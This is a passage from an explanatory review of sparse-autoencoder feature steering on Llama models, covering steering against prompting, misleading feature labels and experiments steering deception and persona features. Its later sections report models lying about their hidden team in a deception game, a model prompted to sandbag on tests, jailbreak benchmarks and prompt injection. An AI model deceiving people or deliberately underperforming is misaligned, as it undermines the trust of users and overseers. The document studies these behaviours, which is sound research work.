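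Avoiding such high values was one of Louapre's reasons for trying clamping, but that would more naturally explain an improvement in fluency than an increase in references. Another possible explanation is that clamping counteracts features that suppress the concept, but Louapre didn't test this. In the *AxBench* ablations on Gemma 2, by contrast, clamping did worse than adding on average, although it improved markedly in the larger of the two models.

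Repetition was a larger problem. In the steered replies, 27% of three-word sequences were repeats, and repetition correlated with fluency at −0.9 across the tests. Louapre lowered the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, from 1.0 to 0.5 and added a repetition penalty of 1.1, which reduces the scores of tokens that have already appeared. These changes made the replies more fluent and better at following instructions, with no loss of references. *AxBench* left out such a penalty because it often doesn't resemble how people normally use a model.

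Steering several features at once was the least successful idea. Louapre found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower across the seven layers that Arditi's set covers, and kept the eight in layers 11 to 23. Trying every combination of strengths for the eight features would have taken far too long, so Louapre used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next combination to test.

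Steering two features, or all eight, gave only a slightly better harmonic mean than steering one. The replies became more fluent and followed instructions better, but they mentioned the tower a little less. The search may have missed the best combination because the scores were very noisy. The features may also be redundant. For example, those at layers 15 and 19 are most active on many of the same texts, so raising both may add little to the effect of raising one.

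Steering more features can help when a behaviour has several sides, as with the survival questions in the tests of Han's dictionary, but combining features is difficult because their effects don't simply add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the effects of single features predict the effect of a combination. They first removed different subsets of 16 active features from Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. Adding up the single effects still ranked the subsets by their combined effect almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978.

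In a steering experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the correlation was only 0.587. Accounting for interactions between pairs of features raised it to 0.779. Steering strengths that work well for single features may therefore work badly together, and anyone tuning them jointly has to deal with the noise that troubled Louapre.

### Auto Steer against a short instruction

Both Goodfire's demonstration and Louapre's main test concern a single feature. Goodfire's Auto Steer chose several features and their strengths from a short description of the goal, and an independent test compared it with putting the same description in the prompt. *Mind the Coherence Gap* used ten goals, such as being professional, creative or technical, and 30 prompts for each. Twenty of the prompts covered general subjects. The other ten were specific to the goal, and half of those made it hard to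 achieve. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered under five conditions:

- **Control:** the prompt alone.
- **Simple prompting:** the goal added at the end of the prompt.
- **Auto Steer:** the prompt unchanged, with Auto Steer's edits applied to the model.
- **Agentic:** Llama 3.3 70B picked three features, and their strengths, from the ten that best matched the goal in Goodfire's search.
- **Combined:** Auto Steer's edits and the goal in the prompt.

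GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 1 to 5 for coherence and for behaviour, with 3 meaning no change in behaviour. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and was worse at producing the intended behaviour than simple prompting, which left coherence intact. Combining the two changed behaviour the most, raising the behaviour score by about 0.4 points, but also lowered coherence.

On the 70B model, the features that Llama picked did better than Auto Steer's on both measures, so some of the trouble probably came from Auto Steer's choices rather than from steering itself. In one example, a model steered to be more creative was asked for a story about a magical forest. It repeated the word "ideas" over and over, mixed with words such as "magical" and "forest". The edits seem to have pushed the model toward the topic of creativity more than toward writing creatively.

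These results come from a week-long project that used one judge and arbitrarily chosen goals. Goodfire also updated its software after the experiments in January 2025, so later versions of Auto Steer may have done better.

Sprejer and colleagues followed it with a larger study that used 14 goals and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They asked the models to reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini again scored behaviour and coherence, but this time the researchers also measured accuracy by checking the answers against the key.

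| Model and method | Behaviour (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, simple prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, combined | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, simple prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, combined | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

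This time Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but the prompt was weak. It raised the 70B model's behaviour score by only 0.02, although a model of that size can normally be funny or sympathetic when asked. A short request attached to an exam question may not have been enough to change the style of the reasoning. Combining the two methods gave the best behaviour score on the 8B model but did worse than Auto Steer alone on the 70B model.

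Accuracy fell most for goals far from the usual style of an exam answer. When Auto Steer tried to make the 8B model humorous, accuracy fell to 32.2%. When the goal was to be educational and accessible, it fell to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Some of these replies may not have contained wrong facts, because the researchers also counted a reply as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer.

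Sprejer and colleagues tested only Auto Steer's default strength. They point out that a lower strength might have preserved more accuracy, and that the default might have suited the 70B model better than the 8B one. This is plausible, since Louapre found that steering worked only in a narrow range of strengths. The study's results are therefore for Auto Steer without tuning, and tuning might have improved them.

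### Where steering has beaten a prompt

Steering has worked better than prompting at making Llama's writing less toxic. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 20 with Llama Scope. They chose features that activated more strongly and more often in safe answers than in unsafe ones, then combined them into one vector. They tested it on SafeEdit, which contains 48 kinds of jailbreak, and on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of openings that tend to lead a model into toxic text. The table gives the average share of safe replies and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

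| Method | Safe replies | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.1% | 44.0% |
| Handwritten prompt | 60.5% | 46.8% |
| Automatically written prompt | 61.1% | 41.6% |
| Ordinary steering vector | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Vector made from SAE features | 72.2% | 39.4% |

Steering clearly beat both prompts, but the dictionary contributed little. The ordinary steering vector achieved nearly the same safety without the loss in mathematics.

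The Llama model in this test appears to be the base version, which would help to explain why the prompts did so little. Wang and colleagues note that the base version of Gemma 2 9B often fails to follow instructions. But steering also beat prompts on the instruct version of that model, so there must be another reason too. Many jailbreaks are designed to make a model ignore its instructions, so they can defeat a safety instruction in the prompt more easily than a change to the model's activations.

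In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model needs steering at every token. They combined ten features from EleutherAI's older dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B into one direction, and added it at each token with a fixed probability. They aimed to reduce toxicity and to make the model continue neutral openings in a fearful or sad way. Steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect.

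The method beat a carefully tuned prompt on all three tasks when enough of the tokens were steered: half or fewer for toxicity and fear, and about 70% for sadness. Steering fewer tokens also does less harm to the text. The researchers also tested Gemma 2 2B, where repetition rose and fluency fell as they steered more tokens.

This comparison probably favoured steering, much as Louapre's favoured the prompt. EleutherAI trained its dictionaries on the base model, and the sample outputs read like continuations of web pages rather than replies from a chat model. A base model may treat a long instruction as more text to continue.

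The scoring also had the same weakness as Goodfire's pirate test. A classifier measured how fearful each text was, but not whether it made sense. A confused continuation about Covid, in which the writer is scared of dying and asks the reader not to die, scored 0.98 for fear.

### A dial or a switch

Goodfire argued in 2024 that steering offers finer control than prompting. A user can ask for a concise answer in a prompt, but steering can raise a feature's value in small steps. Goodfire showed how the average length of replies varied with steering strength. Users could set the level of detail or formality with sliders.

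Other experiments suggest that many behaviours change more suddenly. In *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, Gerlach (2026) steered models toward six emotions. Most individual replies from Gemma 2 9B scored close to 0 or 1. Raising the steering strength mainly increased the number of replies that showed the emotion, not how strongly each one showed it. The average score can rise smoothly even if every reply switches abruptly from neutral to emotional.

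Gerlach thinks the emotion classifier may cause part of this pattern, but also saw it when reading the texts. In the Auto Steer study on Llama, behaviour scores also clustered at 1 and 5. In Goodfire's own pirate test, the style changed sharply at around 0.5, so a slider for pirate speech would have little effect over much of its range and a large effect near the middle.

Gerlach's results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also depended heavily on tuning the steering strength. The score was the harmonic mean of emotion and fluency, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With the best strength for each setting, a direction built from SAE features scored 0.653, slightly above the 0.638 for an ordinary steering vector applied at every layer. With one fixed strength, the SAE direction fell to 0.570, below the ordinary vector's 0.602. Gerlach didn't compare either method with a prompt on Llama.

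### Reasons to steer anyway

Steering may still be useful despite its lower average score, because a prompt can't do some things and does others less reliably. A prompt is part of the text, so later text can contradict it. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. A reader commenting on *Mind the Coherence Gap* suggested that steering might resist such attacks better because it continues at every token. The SafeEdit results give this idea some support, but they concern jailbreaks, and none of these studies tested prompt injection on a steered Llama.

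Goodfire argued that a company with ten kinds of customer could change a few feature values for each instead of maintaining ten prompts. The company could also use a conditional edit to offer a larger discount when a customer seemed angry. Goodfire was selling this service and didn't compare it with a single prompt that has a few adjustable settings. It recommended combining steering with a well-written prompt, and fine-tuning when a model needs new knowledge.

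Steering has some advantages over fine-tuning. *CorrSteer* (2025) reports that steering caused fewer unintended losses than fine-tuning at similar accuracy. Users can also inspect the features it selects, and adjust or remove the steering without retraining the model.

Features can also guide a model's output without changing its activations. The same comment on *Mind the Coherence Gap* proposes generating several replies and keeping the one in which the desired features are most active. This takes more computation, but each reply comes from the unaltered model, so it should do much less harm to coherence.

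The average score may hardly matter to researchers. A prompt changes many features at once, so it can't show what any one of them does. A one-sentence prompt made a better Eiffel Tower chatbot than steering did, but Llama began to describe itself as a large metal structure when Louapre raised a single feature, which is evidence that the feature affects what the model writes.

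## Do Llama features do what their labels say?

When Louapre raised the Eiffel Tower feature, Llama wrote about the Eiffel Tower. Users who pick a feature from a dictionary hope for a similar result, but often have only a short label to guide them. In 2026, several groups tested how reliable these labels are for Llama 3.1 8B. Some labels predicted the steered text well. Others misdescribed what activates the feature, or predicted its effect at one steering strength but not another.

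### Why a label can mislead

A feature's label is based on the texts that activate its encoder, but steering uses its decoder direction, and the effect depends on what later layers do with it. A label that describes the texts accurately may therefore not predict what steering does. For example, a feature labeled "danger" might be active on text about danger but make the model write about safety precautions when its activation is raised.

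Training only loosely constrains a feature's encoder weights to match its decoder direction. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the two. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, the average cosine similarity between them was about 0.8, except in the early layers. In Llama Scope it was much lower at every depth. What activates a feature may therefore be a weaker guide to what it adds to the model's activations in Llama Scope than in Gemma Scope.

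### Coffee in three languages

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope's narrow residual-stream dictionaries. They steered one feature at a time and compared 70 tokens of steered text with 70 tokens of unsteered text from the same random seed.

Their best example was feature 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on coffee words in an English passage and its German and Japanese translations, although it missed some specialist terms such as "portafilter". Its activation also rose steadily across four groups of sentences, from unrelated ones about physics or beetles to ones about cappuccino.

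Steering worked in both directions. Llama continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when unsteered and with coffee at a coefficient of 2. Another prompt described a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. Llama normally answered with Arabica coffee, but at −2 it described a vague health product.

Some of the more abstract features also matched their labels. Steering with a feature for regret and sadness at strength 10 produced a narrator who said the best thing that ever happened to them was "the day I lost my sight". A feature for lists, at strength 15, turned a description of photosynthesis into a lettered list of pigments.

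The paper explains these coefficients in two ways. Its main text uses the word "clamp" but describes multiplication, in which a coefficient of 2 would triple the feature's activation. According to the appendix, the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector, which would mean the method adds a scaled vector instead.

The results fit addition better than multiplication. The list feature was probably inactive on "Photosynthesis is characterized by", and multiplying an activation of zero would not have produced a list. This isn't conclusive, because some features, including the coffee one, are also active on the special token that opens every text, where multiplication could have had an effect.

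If the method was addition, adding 2 is a small change at layer 18. Louapre saw almost no effect from adding less than 5 at layer 15. But a smaller change may be enough for coffee, which is already a likely way to finish a sentence about a favourite drink, whereas Louapre was trying to bring the Eiffel Tower into answers on unrelated subjects.

### Coffins, cameras and cups of poison

Ronge and colleagues also found features with misleading labels.

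| Layer and feature | Label | What activates it | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29, 30028 | "references to coffee" | "coff", including in "coffin" | At −20, a funeral story mentions a casket instead of a coffin |
| 18, 14711 | "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | "exposure" in any sense, including photography | At −10, the word disappears from an explanation of camera settings |
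| 18, 6893 | "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | "Morocco", but also words such as "morsel" and "morals" | At 10, Algeria becomes Morocco; at 15, a daily routine keeps mentioning the morning |

In all three cases, the effect of steering matched what activates the feature, and the label described both incorrectly. Ronge and colleagues take the coffee and Morocco examples as evidence against the idea that SAEs extract human concepts, because these two features seem to track strings of letters. The features are still predictable once someone knows which letters matter.

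Other labels were too vague to tell features apart. Five features in layer 18 have labels about coffee, including "references to coffee and its cultural significance" and "references to cafes and coffee culture". The researchers wrote ten terms to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded to each list. The intended feature scored highest on only two of the five lists. Some terms were rather contrived, such as "caffeine capitalism", so more natural ones might separate the features better.

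Across all 32 layers, more than 150 features have "coffee" in the label. Three have the same label, "references to coffee", but are active on different words and steer the model differently. Each layer's dictionary was trained separately, so two features with the same label aren't necessarily the same.

A label may also leave out the context a feature needs to activate. The feature for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is inactive on the word "coffee" alone. It responds to what follows phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", and text about a cup of poison activates it too. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, is active on almost 97% of tokens. Its label may describe the texts where the feature is strongest, but not why it is active on nearly everything else.

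### When the strength changes the subject

Even a reasonable label doesn't indicate how strongly a feature must be steered. Steering a tennis feature with a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis didn't appear until the coefficient was 2. With a feature for the effects of coffee on health, the model's favourite drink was coffee at 5. At 6 and 8 it was "a simple cup of hot tea", with coffee mentioned only later, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. Steering a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" with a coefficient of 2, 5 or 10 changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin.

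The switch to soccer may have little to do with tennis. The model chose its words partly at random, so even with the same seed, a slight change in the probabilities can lead to a different word. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how often such changes happen by chance. The robin is harder to dismiss as chance because it appeared at three steering strengths.

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the model's behaviour chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. Much of this could be because residual stream activations grow longer in later layers. If their length roughly equals the layer number, as Louapre found on the instruct model, a steering vector of length 5 is as long as the activation at layer 5, a third as long at layer 15 and a sixth as long at layer 30. A fair comparison would scale the steering vector to the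 same fraction of the activation's length at every layer.

Ronge and colleagues say they didn't have the resources to be exhaustive or even representative, so their examples can't be used to estimate how likely a given label is to be wrong. They argue that if people are to rely on steering for safety, even a few easily found failures are a reason for concern. That is a fair objection to trusting labels without checking them.

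### Steering grids

A more systematic check is to steer the same feature at many strengths and compare the results with suitable controls. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) arrange these tests in a grid. The columns are positive and negative steering strengths. The rows are the feature alone, several features together, and a random direction that distorts the residual stream by about the same amount. They point out that the usual check of a label, steering one feature at one typical strength, fills only one cell.

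The researchers tested three small instruct models to study the narrow vocabulary such models use when asked about themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used Goodfire's layer 19 dictionary, the only one of the three dictionaries trained on the same model they steered. When asked questions such as what fascinates it, Llama often used words like "consciousness", "brain" and "mystery". The researchers looked for features that were more active on replies with these words than on the others. The top one was feature 38565, which they labelled as being about an AI's encyclopedic capabilities.

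They added between −10 and 10 units of this feature's direction at every token. At −10, the share of introspective answers that used the typical vocabulary fell from 97% to 40%. At 10, the vocabulary appeared in 80% of recipes for tomato soup, 60% of explanations of a car engine and 50% of instructions for changing a tyre. At 5 or below, it appeared in none of them. The text at 10 stayed coherent, and its wording was slightly more varied than without steering. For this one feature, the effects of steering largely matched the label.

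Ten units is a larger change than it seems from the residual stream's reported average length of 35 at this layer. In the control experiment, adding a random vector of length 17.9 made the stream about 74% longer on average, which suggests a typical length of around 13. A few tokens with very long vectors may have raised the reported average.

### A label for part of the range

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's main argument is that a label can be accurate at one strength and miss a different effect at another. They sort the possible results of a sweep into three kinds:

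- **Monotonic response:** the behaviour becomes steadily more or less common as the strength changes.
- **Mode switch:** a different behaviour replaces it while the text remains coherent.
- **Breakdown:** the behaviour disappears because the text falls apart.

When a feature has a mode switch, its label describes its effect over only part of its range. The clearest case comes from Gemma 2 2B, not Llama. One feature's label described disclaimers that identify the model as an AI and compare it with humans. Without steering, 97% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Adding −200 units of the feature's direction lowered this to 61%, as expected from the label. But every answer was then also written in the first person plural ("we"), up from 6% without steering, which nothing in the label suggested. The wording was almost as varied as usual.

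A feature in Qwen3 1.7B behaved similarly, replacing disclaimers with a contemplative voice, but only 12 of its 96 steered replies were free of heavy repetition. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other convincing cases, which the researchers attribute to Qwen's text becoming repetitive at the steering strengths that change its style. They didn't run the same search on Llama, and they don't estimate how common mode switches are.

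Steering the feature in either direction on Llama reduced the share of replies with disclaimers, from 38% to none at −10 and 13% at 10. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't present this as a mode switch. At 10, one reply described the model as able to process vast amounts of information, which fits the feature's label reasonably well.

### Several features at once

For the rest of the Llama grid, the researchers added two more high-ranking features with almost unrelated directions and changed all three together by the same amount. Changing each by 10 units adds a combined vector of length 17.9, so they also tested the original feature alone and random directions at that length. The table shows the effect on the recipe, engine and tyre prompts, which have nothing to do with introspection. A reply counts as broken if it is nearly empty, repeats one word at least six times in a row or contains a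 long run of one character. Variety is the number of different words divided by the total, relative to unsteered replies.

| Change | Length of the added vector | Broken replies | Variety (unsteered = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, −10 | 10 | 0% | 0.80 |
| One feature, −17.9 | 17.9 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Three features, −10 each | 17.9 | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| Random directions, −17.9 | 17.9 | 0% | 0.90 |
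| One feature, +17.9 | 17.9 | 0% | 0.79 |
| Three features, +10 each | 17.9 | 0% | 0.42 |
| Random directions, +17.9 | 17.9 | 2.5% | 0.94 |

Steering at −17.9 with a feature labelled as being about the capabilities of AI badly damaged the model's instructions for making soup and changing a tyre, while random vectors of the same length did little harm. The feature's direction clearly affects how the model writes ordinary instructions, but its label doesn't suggest this.

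Combining features made the results less predictable. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned the features down, the three together did about as much damage as one feature at the same total length. When they turned the features up, the three did much more. They had predicted that Llama's text would stay coherent, because the model had handled the single feature so well, but the prediction failed whether they turned the features up or down. Ma, Mei and Sala's steering experiment on exam questions supports the same conclusion. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's figures are rough because they come from 24 replies for each combination, all on three prompts.

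The table also shows why a simple repetition test is a risky way to judge steered text. With all three features turned up, the test flagged no replies as broken, although their vocabulary was less than half as varied as usual. A label could seem to pass a steering test only because the model was repeating the right phrases.

### Descriptions from the weights

Liu and Deng avoid activating texts altogether and describe features from the model's weights. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary, they calculate two scores for feature $i$:

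$$r_i(t) = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_t, \qquad p_i(t) = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i) \cdot \mathbf{u}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the vector that represents the token at the model's input, $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the vector the model uses to score it as the next token, and Norm is the rescaling just before that scoring. A high $r_i(t)$ means that the token tends to activate the feature, and a high $p_i(t)$ means that the feature makes the token more likely to come next.

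They then checked whether each feature's top tokens belonged together. A feature passed if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and its scores had to be concentrated on a few tokens. They set each threshold for the output scores at the median for layer 20, so the exact percentages depend on that choice, but the pattern across layers barely changed with stricter or looser thresholds.

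In Llama Scope, many early features passed the test for the tokens that activate them, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The pass rate for the tokens a feature promotes started near zero and rose to more than half at the last layer. Around layer 11, fewer than 1% of features passed either test. The "coff" feature, at layer 29, is therefore where one would expect features to deal with particular tokens. The Morocco feature, at layer 18, shows that such features also occur nearer the middle.

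Some features mainly influence attention. Using a different set of thresholds, Liu and Deng found that about 10% of Llama Scope features could strongly focus the next layer's attention on a few other features. In the layers they tested, removing one of these features changed the model's attention far more than removing another feature that was active on the same token. Such a feature may determine which earlier words the model attends to without making any particular word more likely, and a label that names a topic would not describe this role.

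### The search for reasoning features

A label for an ability such as reasoning is harder to check than one for coffee. Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing texts that work through a problem with texts that don't. But worked solutions also contain more phrases such as "let's break this down", and a feature might respond only to those.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show why an SAE may capture stock phrases rather than reasoning. Suppose the sparsity penalty subtracts 1 from every value and sets any value below 1 to zero. A stock phrase with a strength of 3 along one direction keeps a strength of 2. If the reasoning has the same total strength, measured as vector length, but is spread evenly over 100 directions, its strength along each is only 0.3, so the penalty removes all of it. They derive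 a similar result for TopK, the method used to train Llama Scope. The argument relies on a simplified picture of reasoning, and they offer it as motivation for their experiments.

The experiment on Llama 3.1 8B used Llama Scope's narrow dictionary for layer 16. It compared ordinary text with two sets of worked solutions, one to difficult maths problems and one to general questions. For each set, it selected the 100 features that best separated the solutions from the ordinary text. It then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning.

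Inserting words raised the activation of 83% of the features at least slightly for the maths set and 67% for the general questions. These totals count each feature's best result from several ways of inserting words, so some of the weaker effects may be due to chance. The effect was large for 37% of the features for the maths set and 26% for the general questions.

Gemini 3 Pro then examined 37 of the features that had not responded. For each one, it tried to write text that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and to paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature became inactive. It classified none of the 37 as a genuine reasoning feature. Their activation depended on things like formal style, technical vocabulary and phrases about planning. In the main experiments, on two Gemma 3 models and the DeepSeek version of Llama 3.1 8B, none of the 248 features examined this way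 was classified as a genuine reasoning feature either.

Ma and colleagues deliberately made the definition strict, and no feature has met it, so it's hard to know how good a feature would have to be to pass. They also acknowledge that reasoning might be spread over many features, which this test would miss. Still, labeling a single Llama feature "step-by-step reasoning" requires much better evidence than a difference in its activation between two sets of texts.

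These Llama results show only what activates the features. The study's one steering experiment was on Gemma 3 12B, where raising each of three features by twice its maximum activation either lowered accuracy on difficult exam questions or left it unchanged. Raising a Llama feature that responds to "let's break this down" might still make the model work through a problem, because writing that phrase could lead it to do so.

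### Would better labels solve the problem?

Many of these failures may come from the labels or from how people choose features. Researchers could label features by their effect on the output, or select those with the strongest effects, as some have done with Gemma 2. Ronge and colleagues favour a similar shift in emphasis towards effects, and compare it to approving a drug, which requires good evidence about its effects on patients but not a complete account of how it works.

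Their own examples support part of this reply. Labels such as "words that begin with coff" and "the word exposure in any sense" would have predicted both what activated those features and what steering them did. Labels can also help select features, as when Wang, Wu and colleagues used them to refine a steering vector.

Liu and Deng provide the most direct evidence from Llama that a description based on a feature's output can predict its effect. They studied eight layers from 16 to 30 and chose features whose top promoted tokens were related. They then ran the model on the text where each feature was most active. Removing the feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 1.2 at layer 16 and 4.6 at layer 30. A change of 1.2 multiplies or divides the odds of that token by about 3. Removing another feature that was active on the same token changed that score by about 0.1.

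The comparison probably favors the chosen features. Each was at its peak activation, and the researchers matched the lengths of the decoder directions but not the activations, so they may have removed a larger vector than they did for the comparison features. They also removed features instead of raising them, and measured only the effect on the next token. The method covers later layers best, while most successful steering of Llama has been in the middle layers.

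Even with better labels, a feature's effect would still depend on steering strength. No short description of the coffee-and-health feature would let a user predict that it produces text about coffee at strength 5 and tea at strength 6. Separate labels for three features also would not show how much damage they do together. None of these studies has relabelled Llama features by their effects and tested whether the new labels predict steered text better than the old ones.

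Users can test the feature they intend to use at several strengths, on both relevant and unrelated prompts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this on a laptop, with 420 replies for their main Llama feature. Testing all of the roughly 65,000 features in a dictionary this way would take about 27 million replies, so people will still need labels to decide which features to test.

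## What have researchers concluded from steering deception and persona features?

The effect of steering a deception feature is harder to check than that of a coffee feature, because readers can see whether a text mentions coffee, but honest and dishonest answers can look identical. In October 2025, researchers reported that Llama 3.3 70B claimed to be conscious far more often when they turned down features for deception and roleplay. They suggested that the model might be playing a role when it denies having experiences, rather than when it claims to have them.

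### The experiment on claims of consciousness

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) began with a prompt that tells a model to focus on its own focusing and to keep feeding its output back into its input, without mentioning consciousness. Six of seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models then described a subjective experience in at least 96% of 50 trials. In the three control conditions, the models were asked for a history of Rome, asked for ideas about consciousness, or given no opening prompt. These almost never led to such descriptions, except in Claude 4 Opus.

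The steering experiment used the same prompt on Llama 3.3 70B, through Goodfire's Ember service. The researchers steered each of their six features at strengths from −0.6 to 0.6 on Ember's scale and collected ten replies at each setting. They asked the model, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and requested an honest, direct and authentic answer. They identify the features by label and describe no separate test of whether these are active when Llama deceives someone.

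A companion page by Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gives the results for each feature. Without steering, 30% of Llama's replies were yes, apparently from a single set of ten. The table combines the three strongest settings in each direction, so each figure covers 30 replies.

| Feature label | Yes when turned down (−0.6 to −0.4) | Yes when turned up (0.4 to 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 87% | 27% |
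| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 80% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 83% | 17% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 63% | 13% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 70% | 20% |
| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 3% |

In the main test, Berg and colleagues turned two to four randomly chosen features up or down together, with 50 trials in each direction. Llama claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials with the features turned down and 16% with them turned up.

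The researchers argue that if the claims were roleplay, turning up the deception and roleplay features should have produced more of them. It produced fewer, so they suggest that the denials may be the roleplay. This argument assumes that the features track deception, that turning them down makes Llama more honest, and that the denials are therefore the less honest answers.

### Do the features track deception?

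The labels alone are weak evidence, since some Llama features respond to something quite different from what their labels describe. The results in the table don't follow the labels closely either. Turning down the two features with the plainest deception labels had the weakest effects, while turning down the feature for concealing an artificial nature had the strongest. Turning that feature up almost eliminated Llama's claims of consciousness, although its label, taken literally, suggests that Llama would pretend to be human and so be more willing to make them.

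Berg and colleagues would say that the model is role-playing when it makes the denials. But the label may instead be a poor description of the feature's effect on the output. The researchers can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right, because they rely on the labels to interpret the result.

A better test is to steer such features while the model is clearly lying. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game adapted from Secret Hitler in which players belong to secret teams. The model plays the hidden leader, reads a made-up record of the first rounds and then has to say which team it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

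They then steered Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's dashboard, using a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs. (The paper calls the dictionary LlamaScope, but Fudan's Llama Scope doesn't cover the 70B model.) Llama was the "Slugmaster" and kept claiming to be a snail. The researchers tried more than 100 features related to deception, and none of them stopped the lie when turned all the way down to −1 or up to 1. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas did stop Llama from mentioning bananas.

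One of the features that failed was labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the same label as one of the six features in the consciousness experiment. Both groups used Goodfire's service on the same model, so it was probably the same feature. Its failure to stop an obvious lie seriously weakens the claim that it controls honesty.

The evidence is preliminary. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each steering test. They also told the model to play a secret role, so lying in the game may depend on different features from lying to a user. Still, their results show that steering a feature labeled as deception doesn't necessarily control whether the model lies.

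### Does turning them down make Llama more honest?

Berg and colleagues have one piece of evidence on this that doesn't involve consciousness. They applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model judged 44% of the answers truthful when the features were turned down and 20% when they were turned up. The share of truthful answers was higher with the features turned down in 28 of the 29 categories the researchers could compare.

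The paper gives no score for the unsteered model. Turning the features down helped if Llama normally scores 30% on this test, but if it normally scores 60%, steering in either direction made its answers worse, and turning the features up made them worse still. The second case is a real possibility because strong steering toward harmless pirate speech also made this model get facts wrong.

TruthfulQA also measures accuracy, which isn't the same as honesty. A model may repeat a popular myth it learned in training without any deception. The judge had only the question and Llama's reply, without a reference answer, so the scores depend on the judge's own knowledge.

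Steering unrelated features would have shown how much of the gap comes from disturbing the model in any way. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes a small project that made this comparison. The researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B to sandbag, which means to do worse on a test than it could, and steered it with five features related to sandbagging, five related to expertise and five unrelated ones. Steering recovered up to about 25% of the model's true ability, but the results were mixed, and the relevant features did only slightly better than the unrelated ones. Without the unrelated features, the recovery might have looked like evidence that the researchers had found the features that cause sandbagging.

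### Are the denials less honest?

Even if turning the features down makes Llama more honest in general, the steering could change its answer about consciousness for a reason other than honesty. For example, it might make Llama more likely to say yes to any question.

Berg and colleagues repeated the steering under their three control conditions, with 20 trials each, and got no claims of experience whether they turned the features up or down. This rules out a very strong general push toward yes, but not a moderate one. Turning the features down had raised the rate of claims from 30% to 96%, which multiplies the odds by about 56. If Llama claims experience only once in 10,000 replies under a control prompt, the same push would raise that to about one in 180, and 20 trials would usually include no claims. A more sensitive check would be to steer the same features while asking Llama other yes-or-no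 questions that it normally answers yes to about 30% of the time.

The control results also limit what the researchers can conclude about Llama's everyday denials of experience. If those denials were lies that steering removes, some claims of experience should have appeared under the control prompts too. Berg and colleagues think the effect depends on the model attending to its own processing. On that view, Llama might have an experience to report only after the self-referential prompt, and its ordinary denials could be honest.

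Another objection is that companies train models to deny being conscious, and the steering may just weaken that training. Berg and colleagues reply that in that case it should have weakened other trained restrictions too. They tested 20 replies in each of five areas, including violence and self-harm, and scored them from 1 to 5 for harmful content. With the features turned down, the averages stayed between 1.00 and 1.35. The steering therefore doesn't switch off safety training in general, but it could still weaken the habit of denying consciousness, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out such a partial effect. Turning the features up raised the toxicity score from 1.00 to 2.05, so these features affect more than talk about consciousness.

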